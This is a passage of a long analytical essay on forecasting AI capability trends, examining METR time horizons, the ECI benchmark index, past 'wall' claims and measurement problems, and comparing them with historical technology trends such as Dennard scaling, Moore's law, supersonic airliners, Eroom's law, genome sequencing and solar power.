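Ge and colleagues also proposed multiplying two S-curves, one for a model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. The basic curve passed its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning curve was due to pass its own in June 2026. The product stayed close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then began to level off. On the seven-month trend, the horizon in mid-2026 would be between four and seven hours, depending on the starting model. An S-curve has reached half its final height at its inflection point, so if the basic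 curve had finished rising by mid-2026, the plateau would be at most 14 hours, which GPT-6 Astra also seems to have passed.

The idea behind the model survives this failure. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about any number k of S-shaped waves that multiply one another, with inflection points evenly spaced at times α, 2α, 3α and so on:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

A wave grows almost exactly exponentially well before its inflection point, by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, and is nearly flat well after it. The growth rate of f therefore depends on how many waves are still to come. With five ahead, f grows about 148-fold per unit of time, with three 20-fold, and with one 2.7-fold. After the last wave, f levels off. Over a short period, f looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, although it is made entirely of S-curves.

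In this model, growth gradually slows if the supply of waves is fixed. Growth in METR's series sped up instead, with the doubling time falling from about seven months to about four or less. The model can explain this only if new waves joined faster than old ones ran out, or if the new ones were stronger. Either is believable, because reasoning was a new source of progress and AI's help with research may be another. But then we can use the model to predict a plateau only if we know that no more waves are coming, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology. Their paper gives a good reason not to treat the exponential as a law of nature, but no reason to expect it to end in any particular year.

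### Three claims of a wall

Since 2022, critics have said at least three times that AI was hitting a wall. In March 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. In August 2025, after many users found GPT-5 disappointing, The New Yorker published Cal Newport's *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* The ECI measures how much models improved in the year after each.

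| Claim | Best ECI at the time | Best ECI a year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 7.2 |
| November 2024 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 16.4 |
| August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 12.5 |

The gain in the top row is the least certain, because GPT-3.5 was tested on few of the benchmarks and its score could be anywhere from 104 to 122. But no plausible reading of the table shows progress stalling.

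Marcus had a better case on reliability than on the pace of progress. He complained in the essay that larger networks still made strange errors and could not be trusted where mistakes had serious consequences. More than three years later, GPT-5 still failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so his complaint still had some merit even as scores rose quickly.

The 2024 reports were partly right too. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It scored 137.6, two points above the trend line for ordinary models, so that line had not flattened. But o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and no ordinary model caught up. People who concluded that developers needed something besides larger pretraining runs were right, but those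 who expected AI progress to slow soon were wrong, because OpenAI had already released its first reasoning models in September 2024.

GPT-5's score of 150.0 was almost exactly on the trend, and it disappointed people mainly because they had imagined a bigger improvement. It scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months before, but nearly 24 points above GPT-4. When a company releases models every few months, each improves only a little on the last, so a reader who looks only at the latest improvement will often think progress has stalled.

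Real lulls also occur. In the two months after GPT-5's release, the record rose by only 0.3 points, while the trend line rose by more than 2. Between June and the end of August 2026, the record did not rise at all, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models. Both lulls ended with a model that returned the record to the trend line or close to it. Growth appears to speed up if the measurement starts at the end of a lull, and to slow down if it stops during one. From October 2025 to April 2026, the record rose at 21 points a year, but from GPT-5's release to the end of August 2026 it rose by 12.5 points in just over a year.

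### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters who expected progress to continue also made large errors, usually by underestimating its pace. In January 2026, Cotra, who follows the field closely, forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, but revised the forecast in March in light of Claude Opus 4.6. METR then had 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also built an imperfect web browser and C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress.

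The revision was right. A 12-hour horizon in February that doubled every four months would reach 24 hours in June and nearly 80 by the end of the year. METR's November update put the best models' horizon at about a work week, well past Cotra's January figure more than a month before the end of the year. Cotra's January forecast had the rate wrong, and because the forecast was precise, one new measurement was enough to show the error.

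*METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. None has come in 2026, at least on METR's tasks, though the forecast could still come true in 2027. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, the pace reported in November. METR suggested in March 2025 that the doubling time might already be three to five months, and this has turned out to be more accurate than its headline figure. That was partly luck, since the suggestion rested on only six models. A forecaster who always extrapolated from the last six points would also have predicted several plateaus that never came.

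In October 2026 Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. The public was furthest off, along with superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, a level the companies passed by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, and the heads of AI companies, who have a commercial interest in optimism, were slightly too optimistic. The comparison covers one unusually fast period, in which anyone with high expectations would have done well, so it is weak evidence about who will be right in the next one.

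Todd also missed by a wide margin, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. The miss looks so large partly because a logistic curve links ability to benchmark scores, and on that curve moving from 32% to 94% takes the same improvement as moving from 1% to 25%. A forecaster who underestimated progress by the same amount on a harder test would have been off by 24 percentage points instead of 62. Comparing forecasters by their errors in ability, or in months, avoids this distortion.

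## Whether the measures still track ability

Comparing forecasters by their errors in predicting AI ability requires a reliable measure of that ability. The usual choices are the ECI and METR's time horizon. The trend in either can bend when the pace of AI progress hasn't changed, or stay straight when it has. Models can also improve on both measures while remaining poor at work the tests leave out.

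### Running out of hard questions

Researchers call a benchmark saturated once its scores flatten near 100%. MMLU, a set of exam questions used to test Gopher and Chinchilla, reached that point, and its lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped write a harder set called Humanity's Last Exam. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best model first scored 13.4% on the new test and that Gemini 3.1 later scored 44.7%. But nobody can say how that gain compares with a rise from 60% to 90% on MMLU, so scores from a saturated test and its replacement don't form one continuous trend.

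METR avoided this for a while because it measures all its tasks on one scale, human working time. But none of its roughly 230 tasks took people more than 30 hours, so once a model could do most of the long ones, few failures remained to show where its success rate fell to 50%. The fitted curve then depended heavily on how the model did on much shorter tasks.

METR showed in March 2026 that a model's measured time horizon can fall when its results improve. It edited the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Without failures on easy tasks, the curve could drop more steeply and reached 50% sooner. Leaving out the 15% of tasks that are public cut the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 post by the LessWrong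 user shash42, had made a similar point about earlier models. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

METR's May warning about estimates above 16 hours reflects this weakness. Cotra reported an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which spans 3.6 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The low end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours.

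### Tasks that need judgment

The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November let METR measure more capable models. The update also included open-ended tasks relevant to AI research, and models did badly on these. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

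A score of zero, much like a perfect score, can hide improvement. Models could get much better at designing evaluations before one of them produced a useful design, and the series would stay flat until then. The November results therefore show a weakness but not how fast models are improving. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations but said that much more work was needed.

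These results fit METR's earlier findings. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. A forecaster who extends METR's main trend line is therefore forecasting performance on work that can be checked automatically. The ability to choose a research direction may improve at a different pace, which nobody has yet measured well.

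### Distances without a unit

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the ECI and the time horizon put models in roughly the right order but do not reliably measure the distances between them. More tasks would not solve this deeper problem. A student who gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but we would not say 50% better. Claims about how fast AI is improving need an interval scale, on which each step represents the same amount, as with degrees Celsius.

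In the ECI, the distances come from the logistic curve that links scores to ability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 27% is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a model that scores 88% is two units above it. A different curve would give different distances, and Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores equally well. In their index, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is also about twice as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the earlier jump more impressive. Benchmark scores alone cannot show which jump in ability was larger.

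Lewis noticed that a model's time horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points it gains in the share of METR's tasks it completes. The table applies that rule to five models.

| Model | 50% horizon (minutes) | Gain in minutes | Approximate gain in share of tasks completed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 | | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 39 | 35 | 20 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 137 | 98 | 11 |
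| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 293 | 156 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 719 | 426 | 8 |

Measured in minutes, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is larger than all earlier progress combined. Lewis finds it absurd that one version update could be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in points, the largest step is from GPT-4 to o1, which also took the longest. Both columns describe the same models on the same tasks, so "exponential" and "roughly linear" can both be accurate descriptions of the same progress. Some of the acceleration also appears in points, where the gain per month rose from about 0.9 between GPT-4 and o1 to more than 2 in the last two steps.

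Lewis suspects that the exponential trend comes from people, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person takes some multiple of the time a more able person needs. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from maintaining METR's code, so whether something counts as a "two-hour task" depends on who does it.

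### An artefact that both series may share

The ECI and the time horizon both sped up in 2024, but one doesn't necessarily confirm the other, because Lewis thinks a change in the tests could have caused both accelerations. About a quarter of METR's tasks are very short single actions, and most of the rest need many steps in a row. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises from 90% to 95%, its success on a one-step task rises by five percentage points, but its success on a ten-step task rises from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look like an acceleration once models had mastered the short tasks and started to improve on the long ones. METR's scores speed up at about that point.

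In the ECI, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multistep reasoning, the strengths of the reasoning models that arrived at about the same time. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if progress really had accelerated and the ECI had correctly adjusted for the sharper benchmarks.

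Comparing developers can help distinguish a bend in the tests from a bend in AI progress. A bend caused by the tests should appear at the same score for every developer. Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025, when its best model scored about 147 on the ECI. OpenAI's models had passed that score in June without a bend, so a quirk of the scale at 147 probably doesn't explain Anthropic's speedup. The 2024 bend is harder to test because the sharper benchmarks and the reasoning models arrived together.

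The best reply to Lewis is that many forecasts do not need a unit of ability. A forecast of when models will complete month-long software projects can be made in human hours, which employers already pay for. If the horizon passes 167 hours in June 2027, rescaling the vertical axis does not change that date. Lewis grants that time may be the real unit of ability, but points out that it translates poorly into economic value. While horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of programmers went from finding that AI slowed them down by roughly 20% to finding that it sped them up by roughly 20%.

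The history of temperature measurement gives some hope for a better scale. Mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly between their fixed points, and scientists improved the theory and the instruments until they had a scale that did not depend on the liquid. But AI has few fixed points like the freezing and boiling points of water, and Lewis expects the work to be harder. Until someone develops such a scale, the reply succeeds for tasks like those METR uses. A forecaster interested in other work has to show that an hour of METR's tasks corresponds to an hour of that work.

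### What the statisticians found

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it. In October 2026, Fithian and Drew Nguyen reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models without this assumption. They estimated each task's difficulty mainly from which models solved it, then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. The spline showed the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. On all 12 of their measures, it also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did. The largest corrections were for models with published horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

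The spline analysis also gives each model an ability score, and after rescaling, those scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Although the published figures are poor estimates of human minutes in the flat range, they are therefore good estimates of ability on the statisticians' scale. This weakens the suspicion that the chart exaggerates progress between GPT-4 and o1. It does not answer Lewis's objection, because ability here still means the odds of completing METR's tasks.

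They also found that repeated attempts add less information than one might expect. If attempts were independent, about 60% of model-task pairs would show all successes or all failures, but the actual figure was 83%. Running a model eight times on the same long task is therefore no substitute for running it on eight different long tasks, which are slow and expensive to make.

The curve relating human time to difficulty for AI could flatten or steepen again beyond the old 30-hour limit. If tasks of 40 and 200 human hours were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement would raise horizons sharply. If difficulty rose steeply in that range, steady improvement would look like a plateau. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses METR's data to fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, then estimates human times for benchmarks that lack them. Those estimates could also be wrong if the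 slope changes.

Time horizons are also uncertain because they depend on uncertain estimates of how long tasks take humans. METR found that 80% of individual human attempts fell within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' guesses fell within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they appear. One rough correction lowers the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or two months of progress at the recent pace. ErnestScribbler's November check found that doubling times were stable but horizon levels were not. Allowing for uncertainty in human times widened its confidence intervals by 14%.

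A stable doubling time in past data doesn't show that the trend will continue. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, found that four reasonable trend shapes fit METR's data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The choice of curve fitted to each model's results matters less for ranking the models. On a collection of mathematical puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) replaced METR's logistic curve with exponential decay and ranked the models in much the same order. However, the study treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people and tasks chosen.

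### The same models at work

OpenAI published figures in November on tasks its researchers had given to coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share of those tasks that the agents completed without human help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

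Fitting a logistic curve to each month's pair of shares, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the bands, gives rough time horizons. The 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to the recent pace on benchmarks. However, METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a work week, some 18 times as long as the October figure.

Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs trained models for users. Researchers evidently find the agents useful anyway, and some spend up to $23,000 a day on them (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

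Workplace figures are distorted too. Researchers probably delegate harder tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would hide some of the improvement. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's September report left uncertain outcomes out of its success charts, and people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

The gap is wider at 80% success. Naam converted the best ECI score on September 1 into an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. Comparing each company's figure with estimates for matching models gives the smaller ratios of 33 and 41.

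Naam also responds to critics, some of whom doubt that the ECI is the right basis for the comparison. Using METR's results directly still leaves a gap. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon, as with earlier models, it is 7 to 10 hours, or 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure. Critics have also suggested that Anthropic is far ahead. This could explain part of the 133-fold ratio, which uses the best model from any company, but it doesn't affect the comparison of matching models.

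The objection that some delegated tasks are impossible is stronger. Suppose that 15% of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because the agent lacks access to a file it needs. To succeed 80% of the time overall, the agent must succeed at 94% of the rest. With β at 0.86, this makes its measured 80% horizon five times shorter. The same impossible tasks shorten the 50% horizon by only a third, so about a twelvefold gap would remain at 50%. METR's 80% horizon is also fragile. METR (2026) explained in January that its two-parameter curve cannot fit the top and bottom of the success range separately, so a model that improves on hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

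The 50% figures are therefore the better guide, and they suggest that benchmark horizons are at least ten times as long as workplace horizons. Naam found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October. This is compatible with the faster growth at 50% between March and October, but it means reliability may be improving more slowly than the headline trend.

A smaller test at Epoch AI also found a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the organization's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organization expects of its employees.

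### Claims that survive a change of scale or task

Stretching or squeezing a scale can change the size of any gap between scores, and therefore the shape of a trend, but not which model scores higher or the date on which a model first passes a given score.

| Claim | On another scale | On other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Model B is better than model A | Holds | Usually holds for similar work, less reliably for different work |
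| The best models passed a certain score in a certain month | Holds | The date changes, possibly by years |
| One developer covered a range of scores faster than another | Holds | Needs checking |
| Progress bent sharply in a certain month | Holds unless the scale has a kink at that score | Needs checking |
| Progress is exponential, or linear | Fails | Needs checking |
| This year's advance was twice last year's | Fails | Needs checking |
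| Models can do a week of a professional's work | Not a matter of scale | Fails |

Forecasters can use the third row to compare the two companies' speeds without a unit of ability. OpenAI's best ECI score rose from 147.5 to 161.7 in the ten months to April 2026, and Anthropic's rose from 146.9 to 162.5 in the nine months to June. The companies covered nearly the same range in about the same time, and this would be true on any scale that ranked the models in the same order. This suggests that Anthropic accelerated to about OpenAI's pace over that range, though the comparison cannot show how either would do on work that the ECI leaves out.

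METR has found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, though the horizons differ greatly in length, so growth rates may carry over to other tasks better than horizon lengths do. Nathan Witkin, a critic of METR's chart, called this evidence weak in a comment on the website Transformer, because many of those tests rely on guesses about how long humans take and AI companies train hard for all of them. The method fails in fields where human time has little relation to AI success. METR found this for tasks that involve understanding video, and Mertens and colleagues found it across a broad range of paid work, according to Fithian and Nguyen. A forecaster in such a field would do better to track success rates on a fixed set of tasks that today's models sometimes complete but often fail.

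## Technology trends that broke, and some that were wrongly expected to

We can't yet learn from AI's record how a long capability trend ends, because neither the ECI nor METR's time horizon has had a lasting slowdown so far. Other technologies have records covering several decades, in which some trends ended when a background condition failed, some continued past the point where experts expected them to stop, and one suddenly steepened. In each case it helps to ask what the trend depended on, who could see trouble or improvement coming, and how long everyone else took to notice.

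### Clock speed and the voltage that stopped falling

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it takes per second. Intel raised the clock speed of its leading processors about 50-fold in the 1990s, according to *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) by Patrick Gelsinger, then the company's architecture chief.

Much of that gain depended on a rule from IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, the tiny electrical switch in a chip, by a factor κ, and divide its voltage by κ too:

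1. κ² times as many transistors fit into the same area.
2. Each transistor switches κ times as fast.
3. The energy for one switch is proportional to capacitance (the ability to store charge) times voltage squared. Capacitance falls by κ and voltage squared by κ², so the energy falls by κ³.
4. The heat from each square millimeter is transistors × speed × energy, or κ² × κ ÷ κ³. That is 1, so the heat doesn't change.

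With each new generation of chips, engineers usually shrank transistor dimensions and voltage by a factor of 1.4, which let them double the number of transistors and run them 40% faster without extra cooling. This pattern is called Dennard scaling.

The third step requires the voltage to keep falling, but leakage limits how far it can fall. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, passes a threshold. This threshold has to fall along with the supply voltage, or the transistor becomes slow. But heat always gives a few electrons enough energy to get through a transistor that is off. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold. Thresholds were once about 800 millivolts. Dividing that by 1.4 three times would give about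 290 millivolts and multiply the leakage by more than 100,000. The increase was harmless while leakage was tiny, but in chips with 90-nanometer features leakage began to affect total power, and engineers almost stopped lowering voltages.

With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ. A chip that also runs κ times faster gives off κ² times as much heat from the same area, or about twice as much in every generation. Designers had little room for more heat, because they had been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed by giving the chip less to do in each clock cycle. Processors were already approaching 130 watts, about the limit for air cooling.

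Specialists had plenty of leading signs, meaning early evidence, before the trend itself bends, that a condition is failing. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in 1974 that leakage did not scale with everything else. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, lists later warnings, including a 1995 paper in which Dennard and others predicted that leakage would stay fairly unproblematic until 2004. In *Design Challenges of Technology Scaling*, Borkar (1999), at Intel, calculated that if existing trends continued, a processor would use about 2,000 watts by 2010, compared with 100 in 1999. Borkar also projected that leakage power would grow about fivefold per generation.

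In February 2001 Gelsinger told a conference that "business as usual" would not work, because chips would be as hot as nuclear reactors by the end of the decade if designs did not change (The Register, *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips*, 2001). But Gelsinger's paper forecast that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 gigahertz. This allowed for some slowing, since Intel's fastest chip then ran at 1.5 gigahertz, and doubling that every two years would have given about 34 gigahertz. The transistor forecast was right, but Intel's desktop processors in 2010 still ran at less than 4 gigahertz.

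The performance data also contained a lagging sign of the slowdown. AnandTech's *The brakes on CPU power* cites a Swedish study in which processor performance grew 58% a year from 1985 to 1996 but 41% a year from 1996 to 2004. The doubling time had lengthened from about 18 months to two years, a change that is hard to see on a chart while it happens.

In May 2004, Intel canceled its next desktop and server chips and brought forward processors with two cores, or separate computing units, on one chip, as eWeek reported. In October it gave up on a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 and stayed at 3.8, according to The Register's *Intel decides speed matters less these days, kills 4GHz Pentium* (2004). Two months later, the programmer Herb Sutter published *The Free Lunch Is Over* (2004), in which he dated the bend in clock speeds to early 2003 and calculated that the old trend would have produced a 10-gigahertz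 chip by early 2005. He thought that most people had only recently noticed the change.

When the bend came, engineers had known its mechanism for three decades and had had a good estimate of its date for nearly ten years. Intel changed its plans a little over a year later, and programmers took almost two years to recognize the change. Programmers had to adapt because a program written as a single sequence of steps gains almost nothing from a second core. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) describes how such programs kept getting faster, but much more slowly.

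### Moore's law, which people worked to keep

The number of transistors on a chip kept rising after clock speeds stalled. Gelsinger found that it had doubled every 1.96 years on Intel's leading processors since the company's first one in 1971. Moore's law depended on money as well as physics. Smaller transistors were cheaper, cheaper transistors sold more chips, and the sales paid for the next factory. In 2005, Intel's manufacturing chief still presented falling cost as the force behind the law (Holt, *Facing the Hot Chip Challenge (Again)*).

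The industry deliberately maintained this condition. Companies cooperated on a public roadmap that listed what each coming generation of chips would need and marked in red anything nobody yet knew how to make. In the 1999 edition, the editors called the red cells a "Red Brick Wall" that could block further scaling by 2005. The 2001 edition moved the possible date from 2005 to 2003.

Transistors kept shrinking despite obstacles. One was the insulating layer under the gate, which leaked current badly once it was less than about seven atoms thick, as The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains. Engineers had been looking for a replacement since the mid-1990s, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator, which does the same electrical job in a thicker layer.

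Both kinds of leakage appeared in the roadmaps. Leakage through the insulator depended on the material, and engineers could look for a better one. Leakage through a switched-off transistor, however, came from the way heat spreads the energies of electrons, which no new material changes at room temperature. According to the forum comment on the industry's predictions, the insulator problem was easy to foresee, but nobody could say in advance which solution would work. A forecaster who knew only that the roadmap had red cells could not have told which trend would stop.

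In a maintained trend, a public warning also identifies the problems to work on, so it can help prevent what it predicts. This makes warnings harder to score afterwards. The Red Brick Wall looks like a false alarm, but without that warning there might have been less work on new insulators. Maintaining the trend also became steadily more expensive. A new factory cost more than $2 billion in 2001, and the research behind each doubling grew enormously, as Thorstad's figures on falling research productivity show. In the 2010s, new generations of chips began to arrive more slowly.

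As with Moore's law, thousands of well-paid people are working to remove the known obstacles to growth in AI compute, such as any shortage of power. A widely discussed obstacle may therefore already be on its way to being solved. Obstacles deserve more weight when nobody can describe even what kind of thing would solve them.

### Airliners and the price of speed

The DC-3, the standard airliner of the late 1930s, cruised at about 200 miles an hour. The Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, cruised at close to 600. Airliners today cruise slightly slower than the 707 did. A forecaster who assumed that speed would keep tripling every 22 years would have expected about 1,800 miles an hour by 1980 and 5,400 by 2002.

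Flying faster was difficult but still physically possible. An American spy plane, the SR-71, set a record of about 2,190 miles an hour in 1976, the year Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound. But speed had become more expensive. Up to the 707, a faster airliner could make more trips a day, which helped to pay for its engines. Drag rises steeply near the speed of sound, and Concorde burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The United States also banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of sonic booms.

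Airlines and governments could see these signs in their own accounts. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in 1973. Only British Airways and Air France ever flew it regularly, and they retired it in 2003. The companies building supersonic airliners had misjudged whether anyone would pay for them. Many people had expected these planes to take over passenger travel, and Boeing raised the 747's cockpit above the main deck partly so that the plane could be reused for freight.

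Even before jets, the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic rose unevenly, and the trend looks smooth only over long periods. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found at least seven jumps in speed that were each worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including two worth more than a century.

The airliner case is a reason to watch how much customers will pay for further gains in AI ability. The largest training runs could stop growing while larger ones remained feasible, if the resulting models did not earn enough to justify the cost. Prices and revenue per model might reveal this in advance, but benchmarks would not.

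### Drug discovery, a decline that ended as it got its name

Some steady trends are declines. US drug approvals per dollar of research, which Thorstad cites as a case of diminishing returns, halved about every nine years from 1950, according to the summary in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. At that pace, they would fall about a hundredfold in sixty years. Scannell, Blanckley and colleagues (2012) named the pattern Eroom's law, "Moore" spelled backwards, in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*.

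Scannell's group proposed several causes. A new drug has to be better than the drugs doctors already prescribe, and the number of those keeps growing. The group compared this to a songwriter having to compete with the whole Beatles catalogue. Regulators also demanded more evidence over time. And companies moved toward screening large numbers of chemicals against a single molecular target, although nobody understood most diseases well enough to choose the right target.

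During the same decades, the laboratory tools used in drug research became cheaper at least as fast as computer chips did, a contrast Scannell stresses in a later essay for the OECD. A forecast of new medicines that extended the trend in tools would have been wrong by several orders of magnitude. Forecasters take a similar step when they infer economic value from AI benchmark scores.

The decline in drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010. *Talking About Eroom's Law*, a blog post with data up to 2024, puts the low point at about 0.4 between 2012 and 2015, with a slight rise since. If the halving had continued from 2012 to 2024, the figure would have fallen to about 0.16. Nobody at the time could have been confident that the trend had changed, because a few good years could have been noise. In 2012, Scannell's group described a 60-year regularity that had probably ended about two years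 earlier.

The recovery may also be smaller than it appears. Scannell links it to new drugs having fewer eligible patients. A count of approvals treats a drug for a rare cancer the same as one for high blood pressure, so the ratio can rise when companies develop drugs for smaller groups of patients, even if research has not become better at finding medicines. Part of the break would then come from how output is measured, much as the trend in a benchmark index can change when its mix of tests changes.

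### DNA sequencing and a change of method

The cost of sequencing a human genome is the clearest case in this group of progress speeding up. The US National Human Genome Research Institute has tracked spending at its own centers since 2001, when a genome cost about $100 million. For six years the cost fell roughly in step with Moore's law, and in January 2008 it began to drop far faster.

The centers had switched from Sanger sequencing, which reads DNA in a limited number of separate fragments, to machines that read enormous numbers of fragments at once. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes the institute's figures, lists the cost of sequencing a genome as about $3 million at the start of 2008 and well under $1 million by the end of that year. The old trend had depended on everyone continuing to use the same technique, a condition hardly anyone would have thought to write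 down.

People in the field had good reason to expect the change, because the institute had been funding research toward a $1,000 genome since 2004 and one company had been selling a new type of sequencer since 2005. A forecaster who knew only the cost series would have seen no sign of it until the price fell. The change was widely recognized about two years later. By September 2010 the institute put the cost at less than $40,000, and Physics Today (2010) described it as falling about tenfold a year.

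That description led to an error in the opposite direction. If the cost had fallen tenfold each year, a genome would have cost $400 by late 2012, and one speaker quoted in the article expected the $1,000 genome within a couple of years. The cost didn't reach $1,000 until about 2015, and it was still around $500 in 2022. The following table compares the actual figures with the two trend lines a forecaster might have drawn.

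| Date | Moore's-law pace from January 2008 | Tenfold a year from September 2010 | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | $3 million | | $3 million |
| September 2010 | $1.2 million | $40,000 | Under $40,000 |
| September 2012 | $600,000 | $400 | Several thousand dollars |
| 2022 | About $20,000 | Far below one cent | About $500 |

The new method cut the cost of sequencing a genome enormously over a few years, and then the decline returned to something close to its earlier pace. Between 2010 and 2022 the cost fell about 80-fold, halving roughly every two years. In 2010 nobody could have told whether the faster decline would last, and forecasters have the same difficulty with AI's recent acceleration. Reasoning models have now been improving quickly for two years, about as long as genome costs had been plunging when people began to treat the plunge as normal.

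### Solar power, which never levelled off on schedule

In early 2016, the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that the world would add about 50 gigawatts of solar capacity a year and that growth would level out from 2017, according to a report carried by Pulse Ghana. In 2018, the main scenario in its annual *World Energy Outlook* had annual additions declining to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). Actual additions reached almost 135 gigawatts in 2020 (PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*) and more than 500 in 2024.

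The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made the pattern famous with a chart of every International Energy Agency (IEA) solar projection since 2002, which Green Car Reports' *Soaring growth of solar power demonstrated in one chart* (2017) published. Actual additions rise steeply on the chart, while each year's projection branches off as a nearly flat line. Every year, the IEA started from the latest figure but projected much the same flat line, as *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* also found. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) covers a review of the outlooks back to 1993, in which even the scenarios most favorable to renewables fell far short of actual solar growth.

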